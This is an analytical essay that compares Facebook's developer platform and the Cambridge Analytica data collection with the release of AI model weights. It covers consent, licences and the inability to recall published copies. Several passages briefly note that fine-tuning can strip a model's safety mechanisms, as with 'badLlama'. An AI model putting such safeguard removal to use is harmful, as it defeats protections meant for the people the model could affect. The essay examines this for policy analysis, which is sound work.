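# Facebook's developer platform before Cambridge Analytica as an analogy for releasing AI model weights

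## The two kinds of release and the argument that links them

From April 2010 until April 2015, Facebook let outside software developers collect information about the people who installed their apps and about those people's Facebook friends. One of these developers, a Cambridge University researcher named Aleksandr Kogan, passed what he had collected to a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica. Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015 and was never able to confirm that every copy was gone. Several AI companies, including Facebook's parent, renamed Meta in 2021, now publish the weights of some of their models (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. Both kinds of release give strangers a valuable file. Whether the Facebook episode is a good guide to how publishing weights will go depends on the details of each, starting with what exactly an outsider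 receives.

### What Facebook gave to developers

An application programming interface, or API, lets one program request data or actions from another. A weather app, for example, usually gets its forecast by sending a place name to a forecasting service's API and displaying the numbers that come back. Whoever runs the API decides which requests to answer and can stop answering them.

Facebook Platform was a collection of such interfaces, together with tools for building on them. The U.S. Department of Justice described it in its *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), filed when it sued Facebook over its handling of user data. Developers used Platform to read user data and to write apps, such as games, for Facebook's users; other websites used it to let visitors log in with their Facebook accounts. In April 2010 Facebook opened the first version of its Graph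 API, through which apps could read people's profiles. An app showed the person installing it a screen listing the kinds of data it requested. Once that person agreed, Facebook sent the developer the data, along with data about the person's friends. The Department put the number of developers with such access in the millions.

The most important point for the comparison with AI is that Facebook sent user data to developers. When an app requested the pages that a user had "liked", Facebook's server sent the list, and the developer's server could save a copy that Facebook did not control.

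Kogan put an app on Facebook Platform in 2013. In 2014 his company, Global Science Research, contracted to supply data to SCL, the British group that included Cambridge Analytica, and paid people to take a personality quiz through an app called "thisisyourdigitallife". A few hundred thousand people installed it, and because apps could also read friends' data, the company obtained data on perhaps 87 million people. The *Guardian* reported the transfer in December 2015, and Facebook asked those involved to delete the data and certify that they had. In March 2018 the *Observer* and the *New York Times* reported that copies had survived, turning a minor story into an international scandal.

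### What an AI developer gives to users

Weights are the numerical values that determine how a model turns an input into an output (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024, *Open-Access AI*). Anyone who has them can generally run the model and change it. For example, an engineer could train a general language model further on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics until it wrote in his style. This further training, called fine-tuning, can also remove a model's safeguards, as with "badLlama", a version of Meta's Llama model that Nobel and colleagues mention.

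A file of weights is thus both information and a tool, and *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) bases its account of AI deployment on this point. People can inspect the file, copy it and pass it on. On the right computer, it can also finish an essay or sort social media posts by their politics. People can copy a database of Facebook "likes" in the same way, but it does nothing until somebody finds a use for it.

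"The right computer" can be an obstacle. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own hardware, even in compressed form, took at least eight specialised processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. Renting hardware is often easier, and the smallest models derived from the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 run on a personal computer. Still, having a model's weights without being able to use them is a much more common problem than having an unusable table of names and birthdays, which opens on any laptop.

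Developers let people use their models in several ways, and the differences between them bear on everything that follows.

With a **hosted model**, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users reach the model through a website or an API. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example. Approved users sent it text and got text back. Because every request passes through the host's machines, the host keeps considerable control. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the host can monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down.

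In a **gated download**, the developer sends out the weights themselves, but only to applicants it approves. Meta did this in February 2023 with the first LLaMA, offering it to academic researchers and others case by case. According to *Democratising AI* (2023), the files were on a public file-sharing network within about a week.

A **public download**, or open-weight release, is available to more or less anyone. The definition in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) allows mild conditions, such as a minimum age, and does not require the developer to publish its code or training data. Many writers therefore avoid the term "open source" for such releases. Meta withheld Llama 3.2's training data and forbade certain uses in its licence, and Nobel and colleagues point out that the usual definition of open-source software rules out both.

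Sources disagree about where the important line falls among these. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws it at the point when weights become publicly available. Shevlane draws it at whether the user has a local copy, which puts gated and public downloads on the same side. His line seems better for the question of recall, since the developer has no more technical control over an approved researcher's copy than over anyone else's. However, gating does give the developer a list of recipients it can at least contact.

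Facebook's release is easy to mistake for hosted access because both use an API. A hosted model's API returns answers while the weights stay on the host's servers, whereas Facebook's Graph API returned the data itself. Facebook therefore looked like a host but was as exposed as a company that gives out downloads. The closest equivalent in AI is a gated download with a very weak gate, because developers generally only had to tick a box accepting Facebook's rules, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

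The analogy is imperfect in two ways. Facebook's users kept producing new data, so the company always had a further supply to cut off, whereas a person who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from its maker. And an API doesn't fully protect a model, since Solaiman and colleagues count the theft of information about the model among the risks of API access.

### The argument in steps

With these distinctions in place, the argument from Facebook Platform to open weights runs like this:

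1. Facebook gave outsiders something that they could copy.
2. Once they had it, only written terms governed what they did with it.
3. Facebook could not see what they did with it.
4. Facebook could not recall it, meaning that it could not get back, delete or disable every copy.
5. Harm followed.
6. A company that publishes model weights also hands over something copyable, under written terms alone, with no view of its use and no power of recall.
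7. People should therefore expect from open-weight releases what came of Facebook's: misuse that the releaser hears about late and cannot undo, with harm as the result.

Someone can accept that a published model cannot be recalled and still doubt that Facebook's release did much damage, or think the damage was grave but blame it on Facebook's failure to enforce its rules. Each premise therefore needs its own test, against the record of Facebook Platform and against what is known about weights.

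On the AI side, the claims about control are the easiest to accept. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer cannot withdraw every copy of a published model, since people may have stored it or uploaded it elsewhere, and cannot make anyone install an improved version. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* argues that written restrictions are hard to enforce and easy for a malicious user to ignore. Someone who holds the weights can remove safety mechanisms, connect the model to other software and redistribute the result, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* adds that this can happen without the developer's knowledge.

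A company can lose control of something without anyone being harmed, and the claim that harm "followed" can mean that the loss of control caused it or only that it came later. Even for Facebook, the harm is less settled than the scandal's fame suggests. Davies (2025) writes in *‘We are less protected’ due to AI, says Cambridge Analytica whistleblower* that it is unclear how the data was used.

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion generalises from one episode involving one developer among millions. That is a weakness if the harm grows with the share of recipients who behave badly, because Kogan may have been a rare exception and his case would then give little idea of what to expect. But if one bad recipient is enough to cause the harm, even rare exceptions matter, and a release to a larger public makes it more likely that the recipients include one.

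Shevlane gives a reason to think that data about people and a working tool differ in ways that matter to the analogy. He argues that a holder of facts, such as personal medical data, can disclose some and withhold others. This is harder with "how to" information, because a recipient who knows enough to do the useful thing usually knows enough to do the harmful one. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that its makers at Microsoft thought often produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users then either got no text at all or found a substitute for the missing code online and had the whole chatbot.

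If Shevlane is right, releasing weights safely is harder than the Facebook case suggests. Facebook could keep sharing app users' data with developers while withholding their friends' data, and in April 2014 it announced that it would. Publishing a model with only harmless abilities is much harder, because anyone who downloads it can train it in the abilities the developer left out. But the difference between facts and tools weakens the analogy in another way. Friends' data concerned identifiable people who had not installed the app, and disclosing it could wrong them regardless of how it was later used. Weights are mostly not about anyone, and people download them for purposes most would welcome, such as running a model privately, adapting it to a neglected language, or checking a company's claims about its product.

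### Who has drawn the comparison

No published work appears to argue this comparison at length. The parts of the argument exist separately, and people who have discussed Cambridge Analytica and AI together were mostly making a different point.

The closest general statement of this argument was first made about privacy. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) described the "copy problem", in which whoever shares a piece of information also hands over control of its use and can afterwards usually rely only on the law or social disapproval. Its examples were medical research, household energy meters and credit scoring. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to AI models. According to that paper, a laboratory that releases a model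 openly cannot verify how others use it and has no technical means of preventing dangerous uses. A licence may let the laboratory sue over a breach, but it may never learn of one.

That covers the argument's claims about copying, written terms, visibility and recall by deriving them from the nature of information, so Facebook isn't needed as a precedent. Facebook's history could add evidence of what happens next. It also helps refine the remedy that Bluemke and colleagues propose, which is to give researchers access to a model through an API. Facebook had an API too, but it didn't protect user data because it delivered that data to developers.

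In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the LLaMA leak. Their worries closely resemble the premises above. They wrote that the model had become available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight" and that, once public, it would always be within reach of criminals. They asked what Meta had done to track its spread and whether it had considered offering access through an API. They also acknowledged that openness helps research and competition. They mentioned that Meta was under a consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, but did not refer to Cambridge Analytica or Facebook Platform.

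Brittany Kaiser, who worked for Cambridge Analytica and later testified about it, draws a comparison with AI that favours open models. In her interview with Davies, she likened Cambridge Analytica's relationship with Facebook to governments' relationship with OpenAI, whose closed systems, she said, now receive far more data, and more sensitive data. She would like public agencies to use open-source AI instead. Kaiser has a stake in the matter, as she leads a subsidiary of an open-source AI company that builds for the US public sector. Her comparison and the argument about weights could both be sound, because hers concerns the data users put into a hosted model rather than what a developer releases. *Before AI Exploits Our Chats, Let’s Learn from Social Media Mistakes* (Kaffee and Pistilli, 2025) also invokes Cambridge Analytica as a warning about people's conversations with chatbots. A chatbot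 company that let outside developers collect those conversations would come closer to repeating the affair than one that published its weights.

The more familiar comparison for open weights is with open-source software. Zuckerberg has appealed to the success of the Linux operating system. Nobel and colleagues examine this analogy and find that it holds only in part.

In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) directly criticizes the argument that nobody can take a model back, though he does not discuss Facebook. He grants that a developer cannot "unrelease" published weights, which is how he summarizes a warning that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave Congress in 2023. But he replies that the power to revoke access comes from an API contract, so it binds only a company's own customers, and the people Amodei feared were never going to be customers.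 Krikorian is chief technology officer at Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software. His reply is strongest where other downloadable models can already do the same things, and weaker when a company is about to publish a model that no other downloadable model can match. It still points to a difference from the Facebook case. Kogan had accepted Facebook's rules, and Facebook knew who he was, whereas a person who gets a model from a file-sharing network has made no agreement with its developer, who may not know that the person exists.

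## What Facebook let apps collect about users' friends

The loss of control described so far would have mattered much less if developers had received data only about their own users. They also received data about those users' friends, whom US regulators later called "Affected Friends". The episode differs most from a release of model weights in how an app reached these friends, how many it reached and what they had agreed to.

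### How a request worked

Suppose Ana installed a quiz app and her friend Ben did not. Once Ana accepted the app's permission screen, the developer could send requests to the Graph API. Facebook's documentation described every person, photo, event and page as an object with its own ID, with connections such as friendship between them. A program could fetch an object's details by sending a request containing its ID. So the app could start from Ana, follow her friendships to Ben and request his details too.

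Ben saw no such screen. According to a 2019 complaint by the U.S. Department of Justice, Facebook didn't require developers to ask friends for permission, and it sent the friends' data automatically once the installer gave permission. The permissions that allowed this were called "extended profile properties", according to a post by the researcher Jonathan Albright that Business Insider reported.

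The Department listed thirty kinds of data that a developer could collect about a user's friend. They included birthday, home town, education, work history, relationship details, and religious and political views. The list also covered the friend's photos and status updates, the pages they "liked", the places where they checked in, the groups they joined, the news they read and the videos they watched. A developer received only the kinds of data its app requested, and most apps presumably didn't request all thirty.

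Ben could have prevented this by changing a setting called "Apps others use", but it was at the bottom of a page about apps, separate from the main privacy page, and someone who used no apps had little reason to open it. Facebook explained there that people who could see a user's information "can bring it with them when they use apps". Unless Ben changed the setting, Facebook shared every category except religious and political views and "Interested in" with any developer who requested it. He could also have turned off Facebook Platform altogether, but then he could not have used any apps himself. Restricting his posts to "Friends" on the main privacy page did not stop apps that his friends used from collecting them, though he might reasonably have thought that only his friends would see them.

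Around the time Facebook settled an earlier Federal Trade Commission case about the same practice in 2012, it added a line to the privacy page reminding users that people they shared with could pass their information on, including to apps. According to the Justice Department, Facebook removed the line about four months after the settlement took effect. Privacy Checkup, a tool Facebook launched in September 2014, highlighted the apps a user had installed but did not list those that had gained access through the user's friends.

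The Department reported that only "a very low percentage" of users changed either setting, but gave no exact figure. Facebook's own survey in 2013 found that users were concerned about sharing data with apps and thought that apps asked for unnecessary information. It therefore seems more likely that many of them did not know the setting existed, or did not understand what it controlled, than that they did not mind. The *Consolidated Complaint* (Weaver and Loeser, 2018), filed on behalf of Facebook users, alleges that the company kept the setting, a panel called "Apps others use", until April 2018, three years after it had generally stopped giving apps friends' data.

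### How much apps requested

Facebook had some idea of the scale while apps were still collecting the data. In September 2013 it audited a set of apps to decide whether to withdraw their permissions. Over thirty days, these apps made hundreds of millions of requests for data including friends' photos, work histories and locations. One app made more than 450 million requests, roughly 33 per monthly user, which implies about 14 million users. An employee who saw the results wrote that "we are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason".

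A month later, senior managers observed that developers were making more than 800 billion calls to the API every month. This figure is the most striking but probably the least informative, because apps call the API for many reasons, including to fetch their own users' data. Reports that managers considered in 2014 were more specific to friends' data, showing that more than 13,000 apps requested it every day.

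The Department put the number of apps on Facebook Platform in 2012 at more than 36 million, so the 13,000 requesting friends' data on a given day may have been fewer than one in 2,500. Perhaps most of the others were abandoned or had no use for that data. The managers also noted that developers were widely misusing the permissions for friends' data, but the complaint doesn't estimate how many did so or explain what counted as misuse. The term could cover both an app that collected more than it needed and one whose owner sold the data.

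### How Kogan's app reached 87 million people

Kogan's project shows what a single app could do with these permissions. The most detailed account is *Opinion of the Commission*, which Commissioner Phillips wrote for the Federal Trade Commission when it ruled against Cambridge Analytica. The company was bankrupt and did not contest the case, so the Commission accepted its staff's allegations as fact. The allegations fit well with other regulators' findings, but nobody tested them in a hearing.

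The idea came from research at Cambridge University showing that a person's Facebook likes could predict their personality. The researchers scored people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Cambridge Analytica wanted to sell this kind of profiling to US political campaigns. In June 2014 Kogan's company agreed to collect profiles from people in eleven US states, score them and match them to voter records that SCL supplied.

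The collection went as follows:

1. A survey company recruited Americans in four waves during the summer of 2014 and paid them a few dollars each.
2. They answered questions about their personality and their politics.
3. During the survey, the app requested access to their Facebook data.
4. If they agreed, the app collected their Facebook user ID, gender, birthdate, current city, list of friends and "likes".
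5. It also collected the same details about their friends, except for the friends' own lists of friends, and added the friends' names.
6. Kogan used the participants' survey answers and "likes" to train an algorithm that could estimate personality from "likes" alone.
7. He applied the algorithm to the friends, who had answered no questions, and generally trusted a score only if the person had "liked" at least ten pages.

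About half of the participants at first refused to give the app access to their own data at step 3, even though they were offered a few dollars. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica then added a promise to the survey that "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". This was false, since a user ID points to one particular profile. The initial refusals also give some indication of what the participants' friends might have said if anyone had asked them.

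Counts of the people who installed the app differ slightly. Phillips gave 250,000 to 270,000, all in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, wrote in its *Complaint* (2019) against Facebook that the survey company recruited and paid about 270,000 people. The ICO (2020), Britain's data protection regulator, wrote to a parliamentary committee that some 300,000 people had used the app worldwide.

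The much larger figure of 87 million comes from Facebook. In April 2018 its chief technology officer wrote in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2018) that Cambridge Analytica might have improperly received the information of "up to 87 million people". Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee and the story's main whistleblower, had estimated at least 50 million, according to Fortune (2018). Facebook's figure was an upper limit. The company said it did not know exactly what the app had shared and had used "as expansive a methodology as possible", according to TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook*.

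Facebook's count of 87 million people works out to 290 per installer if 300,000 people installed the app, or about 320 if 270,000 did. Facebook counted unique accounts, so a friend shared by two installers was counted only once. The ratio varied widely between countries. Facebook (2018) told committees of the German parliament that 65 people in Germany had installed the app. In Britain, the company counted 1,040 installers and at least a million people whose data the app had collected, or more than 960 per installer. Many of the million were probably friends of people who installed the app in the United States or elsewhere, since British installers are unlikely to have had three times as many friends as other installers.

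Many accounts also give a figure of 30 million, which is about how many US users' data Kogan transferred to Cambridge Analytica between the summer of 2014 and the spring of 2015, according to the SEC. Cambridge Analytica was paying for profiles of American voters, so Facebook users in other countries were of little use to it. The ICO found that Kogan's company and SCL matched Facebook users to SCL's records by name, date of birth and location, so someone who used a nickname or a false birthday on Facebook might not have matched anyone. TechRadar put the US part of Facebook's estimate at about 70.5 million accounts, so less than half of the Americans whom the app may have reached ended up in the transferred data.

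The 30 million figure is the better measure of what Cambridge Analytica could do, but the larger number matters more for judging Facebook's decision to open its API, because Facebook had sent that data to Kogan whether or not he went on to sell it. According to Phillips, Cambridge Analytica and SCL spent just over $500,000 on running the app and analysing the results, or less than two cents for each of the 30 million voters. Without access to friends' data, the same money would have bought only the survey participants' profiles.

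### What leaves with a set of weights

Kogan's file was valuable because of the information it contained about particular people. Each person had a row, so a buyer could look up a name, read the person's city and "likes", and join the row to another file about the same person, as SCL did with its voter records.

Model weights are mostly unlike the data that Facebook apps collected about users' friends. The Irish data protection regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. The EDPB's answer, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), describes a model as usually containing parameters that represent statistical relationships in the training data, rather than records that someone could isolate. Someone who downloads the model therefore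 gets a general ability rather than a record about a particular person, such as Ben.

Kogan's algorithm is the part of his project that most resembles a set of weights. He trained it on the survey participants, and it could then estimate the personality of anyone who had "liked" enough pages. The EDPB notes that models trained on personal data are often meant to draw conclusions about people outside the training data. But the algorithm was useless without the friends' "likes", so Cambridge Analytica needed Facebook's data as well. Releasing weights is like handing over the algorithm alone. Anyone who wants to profile people with it has to find the data elsewhere, though this may be easy with a general language model, which can work from the ordinary posts that people publish under their own names.

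The closest match to friends' data is personal information that a model has memorised, meaning that it retained the information from training closely enough to reproduce it later. The EDPB calls such data "absorbed" in the parameters, and it considers that someone may be able to extract it even if the developer never intended this. Users sometimes obtain it by accident in normal conversation. Researchers have also developed deliberate methods, including membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The EDPB concluded from this research that regulators cannot assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. They have to assess each model, and it counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data, or obtain it by querying the model, is insignificant.

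Some models fail this test by design. The EDPB's example is a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice. Publishing that model's weights is much closer to what Facebook did, because the file is about an identifiable person and is useful for that reason.

People may be able to extract personal data from a general model even when it stays on its developer's servers, and publishing the weights adds to that risk. A host can block outputs that contain someone's phone number, for instance, but the EDPB points out that such measures may do nothing to stop a person with direct access to the model from extracting the data. It also distinguishes an internal model, which only employees can reach, from a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack with an unknown range of methods, and suggests that regulators may expect different levels of testing for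 each. Tests against known attacks don't show that a model will resist attacks invented later, when the developer can no longer change or recall the public copies.

It is hard to say how serious this is in practice. The EDPB advised regulators on how to assess models but did not assess any particular one, and the studies it cites go no later than November 2024, so they do not cover the models that companies have published since. Memorised data also differs from Kogan's in quality. His file had the same few kinds of facts about each person, copied from their profiles. A model's output may be inaccurate, as the EDPB notes, because the model inferred it statistically. A buyer who wanted profiles of 30 million voters would find this a very poor substitute, though a person whose address a model reveals could still have a serious complaint.

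### Whose agreement counted

Facebook presented the data collection as users' choice, writing in its statement about Kogan that he had gained access to information "from people after they chose to download his app". This was true of the people who installed the app, although many had agreed because of a false promise. It leaves out their friends, who were more than 99% of the people whose data the app may have collected.

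There is a case for letting one person share data about another, because people's information overlaps and requiring everyone's agreement would prevent much harmless sharing. Ben would hardly object if Ana wrote his birthday in her diary. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) defended people's ability to share their contacts, which include information about others, with apps such as Venmo and Spotify. Schroepfer gave the example of calendar apps that people used to keep track of Facebook events, which include information about who else is attending.

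However, Ana keeps her diary for herself, whereas when she installed the quiz, a stranger received Ben's data. The stranger could combine it with data on millions of others, and neither Ana nor Ben could see where it went next. Facebook came to a similar view, and by August 2013 it had decided to end the practice. In an internal document from that month, quoted by the Department, it wrote that users "should not be able to act as a proxy" for friends who had shown no interest in an app. When it announced the change in April 2014, it said that everyone would have to choose for themselves from then on. The remedy was simple, at least in principle, because Facebook knew who the friends were and could have asked them before sending anything. In April 2018, it was able to tell people on its own site if their information might have gone to Cambridge Analytica.

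When a company publishes a model's weights, two groups of people are in something like Ben's position. The first is the people whose personal data the model was trained on. Many of them have never dealt with the developer, just as Ben had never dealt with Kogan, and some may not know that their data is online. In the EU, a developer does not always need their consent. It may instead rely on a "legitimate interest" if it needs the data for that purpose and the interests of the people concerned do not override its own. The EDPB says regulators may consider, among other things, whether a person had any link to the developer and whether they knew the data was public. People have a right to object to processing on this basis, but an objection made after the weights are public can affect only the developer's own copy and its later models.

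The other, much larger group is everyone on whom somebody might use the model, such as the recipient of a fraudulent message that a criminal wrote with it. These people need not appear in the training data, and they have agreed to nothing. But the developer cannot ask them, since nobody knows who they are until the message arrives. The comparison with Facebook fails here, because Facebook was wrong to send Ben's data without asking him when it could have asked.

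Lack of consent can't be enough to condemn a release on this second ground, or it would condemn many ordinary products. Carmakers don't ask pedestrians before they sell a car. Governments set speed limits and safety standards on pedestrians' behalf, and people can argue about whether those are strict enough. Someone who objects to the risks of open weights is in a similar position to the pedestrian, and has to argue that the risk is too great for the benefit or that the wrong people are deciding how much risk is acceptable. When the developer alone decides whether to publish, the second objection has some force even if the benefit justifies the risk.

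## Written terms in place of checks

Facebook also decided alone which developers could receive friends' data, and approval was a formality for most of them. When registering an app, developers ticked a box agreeing to the Platform Policy, Facebook's rules for outside developers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Facebook did almost nothing else to screen developers or their apps before letting them request data through the first version of the Graph API. It relied on the rules and on punishing developers who broke them.

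### The Platform Policy

The written rules were strict. An app could request only the data it needed to run or to improve its users' experience. Developers had to get consent for certain uses and could not freely sell or transfer the data they collected. They could not give any data, directly or indirectly, to an advertising network or data broker, even if it was aggregated, anonymous or derived from the original. Kogan's personality scores were clearly derived data. People could argue about whether a political consultancy is a data broker, but the policy also restricted selling and transferring user data in general, and Kogan had done both.

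Facebook's checks were much weaker than its rules. An automated tool confirmed that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but Facebook did not check whether the policy met its requirements. Judging from the Department's description, the tool would probably have passed an app even if its policy said the developer would sell all the data he collected. Facebook also routinely granted broad permissions without checking whether the app needed them. It could easily have checked this for a personality quiz, which can score a person's answers without knowing where that person's friends live.

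Facebook maintained that its policies ensured personal information went only to developers who had agreed to protect it. This was literally true, because developers agreed by ticking a box.

### How money affected enforcement

Because Facebook checked so little beforehand, much depended on how it handled violations, which it did only after the developer already had the data. The Department alleged that how severely and quickly Facebook responded depended partly on how much the developer was worth to it. Facebook's 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required an independent assessor to review its privacy controls every two years, but Facebook did not tell the assessor that a developer's value affected enforcement.

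The most specific example dates from 2013, when Facebook was considering which developers should keep their permissions. Internal documents described a threshold of $250,000 spent on mobile advertising with Facebook. The company would ask apps above it to confirm that they needed the data, and apps below it would lose access. The Department presented this as something Facebook considered and did not say how many apps lost access as a result.

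An app's advertising budget doesn't show whether it needs to know where its users' friends went to school. Read charitably, the threshold was a practical way to deal with millions of apps, since a company that spent a quarter of a million dollars on advertising was likely to be a real business that would answer an email. But apps with large budgets probably tended to have more users, so Facebook would have been gentlest with the developers who held the most data.

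The Department alleged that when Facebook prepared the second version of the Graph API, which cut off friends' data, it looked at whether the affected apps bought advertising, brought in revenue or could offer access to their own users' data in return. A Facebook vice president later acknowledged, in remarks the Department quoted from the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had emphasised growth for many years and had begun to focus on enforcement only after March 2018.

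These are allegations, though several rest on Facebook's own documents. The complaint does not mention Kogan, so it is not evidence that money protected him. His case shows how little happened when Facebook looked at an app and objected to what it found.

### The refusal of May 2014

On 30 April 2014 Facebook announced the new version of the API. Its employees had concluded that some data, including work history, "likes" and photos, was sensitive enough that Facebook should review apps' requests for it under the new version. One employee wrote that asking for details of people's relationships was "really bad for user trust".

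In May, Kogan requested extended permissions for his app under the new system. Facebook refused because, by its later account, the app would not have used the data to improve its users' experience. The Platform Policy had always applied this test to every app, and Facebook quickly found that Kogan's app failed it.

However, the refusal applied only to the new version. Facebook had given developers with existing apps at least another year on the old one, presumably so that legitimate businesses could rewrite their software. Kogan's app therefore kept running and could still request data about users' friends. His company did not sign its agreement with SCL until June, so Facebook had already turned him down when he collected the data for SCL.

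Facebook could have acted on what it had learned by blocking Kogan's app immediately, because every request from the app still went through Facebook's servers. Meta could not have blocked a researcher's copy of LLaMA in this way.

### How LLaMA escaped its terms

When Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023, it approved each recipient, which was a stricter check than Facebook's ticked box, but the weights still leaked within about a week. They spread on BitTorrent, where users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single company can take the file down.

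Kogan presented his app as a research tool, and Meta presented LLaMA's limited release as a way to help researchers study problems such as bias. In both cases, the data or weights reached people the company had not approved, because someone with permission to hold them passed them on or failed to keep them safe. But the research purpose was incidental to Facebook, which gave Kogan the same access as a developer making a game. Research was Meta's reason for giving access at all, so LLaMA is the better test of whether choosing recipients carefully helps.

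It did not help for long, probably because a leak becomes likely when enough people have the file, even if each of them is very trustworthy. If a company approves 1,000 people and each independently has a one in 500 chance of leaking the file, the chance that nobody leaks it is 0.998^1,000, or about 14%.

One person's breach could also release a larger share of LLaMA than of Facebook's data. A Facebook developer could pass on only the data that his own app had collected, so a quiz with fifty players could not have leaked much. Meta sent every approved researcher the whole model. Kogan needed hundreds of thousands of participants to collect a file worth buying, but whoever put LLaMA on BitTorrent needed only one copy of the model.

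Cambridge Analytica paid for Kogan's data and had good reason to keep it to itself, whereas anyone could download LLaMA from the network. The LLaMA leak was therefore obvious almost at once, but Meta had far more people to pursue.

In their letter about the leak, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law asked Meta nine questions and requested answers by 15 June 2023. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to stop them from passing the model on. They also asked for any takedown notices or cease-and-desist letters Meta had sent since the leak, and whether it had a policy on when a model was too capable to release. Another question, which would also have fit the Cambridge Analytica hearings, was whether Meta had trained LLaMA on anything its users had posted on Facebook, Instagram or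 WhatsApp.

Meta called the episode a leak, but the senators' main complaint was that its protections were so slight that it should have foreseen wide distribution. They found no sign in the published documents that Meta had considered this possibility. They also objected that LLaMA, when asked for a note from a person pretending to be somebody's son in need of money, wrote it, while ChatGPT declined. This is a fair point about safeguards, although if Meta had trained LLaMA to refuse, some recipients would then have trained it to comply.

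The letter's examples of actual misuse were mild. People had used LLaMA to write dating profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and Stanford researchers had taken down a chatbot built on it because of its false and troubling answers. But the letter came only about three months after the leak, which left little time to find out what people were doing with the model in private.

### The terms of Llama and Muse

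Six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 and dropped the condition that users be researchers. Developers anywhere could download it and use it in their products under a licence Meta had written for the purpose.

Some of Llama 2's terms concerned competition. According to Fortune's *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (2023), any company with more than 700 million users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for a separate licence. This rule would have applied to Snapchat, which had 750 million users, and probably to TikTok. Because Meta counted only that month's users, a company that passed the limit later could apparently keep using the model. Meta also forbade people to use Llama 2 to improve other large language models. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Fortune that Meta seemed to want people to use the model widely without helping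 Meta's rivals.

Meta also attached an acceptable use policy that banned harmful uses, including fraud, malware, weapons development and military use. It banned inferring sensitive information about people without the rights and consent that the law requires. A consultancy that used Llama 2 to guess voters' personalities from their posts might well have broken that rule, so Meta had in effect forbidden a new Cambridge Analytica. If a user broke the terms, Meta could end the licence and require the user to stop using the model and delete it. Despite these terms, researchers linked to the Chinese military later worked with a Llama model.

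Meta took a different approach with Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that it released in August 2026. It has 30 billion parameters, or weights, and runs on a good home computer without an internet connection. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card that describes the model to its users, gives the licence as Apache 2.0. This standard open-source licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the material, mainly on condition that they keep the notices that come with it. In *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, Saini (2026) reports that Amanda Brock, who runs the open-technology organisation OpenUK, sees this as a marked change from Llama because there are no commercial restrictions.

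The licence also has far fewer terms to break. Meta lists as out of scope any use that violates the law, including trade law, and the few uses that Apache 2.0 prohibits. Meta adds that people under 18 are not meant to download or use the model. It refers developers to a separate usage policy, but the card lists no consequences for ignoring it. The copyright permission in Apache 2.0 is irrevocable for those who keep to its conditions. Someone who used Muse Glimmer to write fraudulent emails would be committing a crime, but probably not breaching the licence.

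Meta is not unusual in this. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) lists several earlier models whose developers published the weights with no acceptable use policy, often under Apache 2.0. Some of these developers gave advice in the model card instead. One advised people not to put its model in front of the public without adding safeguards and getting users' consent, which is sensible but works only if readers choose to follow it.

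Meta did check the model itself. Its staff tested Muse Glimmer on questions about biology and chemistry, found it roughly level with other models of its size and weaker than larger ones that anyone could already download, and judged the risk moderate or lower. They inferred the same rating for cyberattacks, and for the risk of people losing control of the model, because a stronger Meta model had received it. A company has good reason to focus on checking the model before it publishes the weights, because it can still change its mind then. Facebook could have examined both the developer and the data it was about to send, but generally examined neither. But Meta was judging its own product, much as Facebook had vouched for its own controls to its assessor.

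On 15 October 2026 Meta released a far larger model, with 816 billion parameters, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). With it, Meta brought back commercial conditions. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business with more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months, including its affiliates, has to notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before selling access to the model through an API. Smaller firms, researchers and independent developers can use it for free.

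In 2013, Facebook discussed a threshold that would have made it more lenient with developers who brought it a lot of money. The $20 million and 700 million thresholds in Meta's licences instead put the strictest terms on the companies best able to compete with it. In both cases Meta drew the line according to its own business, and a company's size is a poor indication of the danger it poses to other people.

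### What a licence can do

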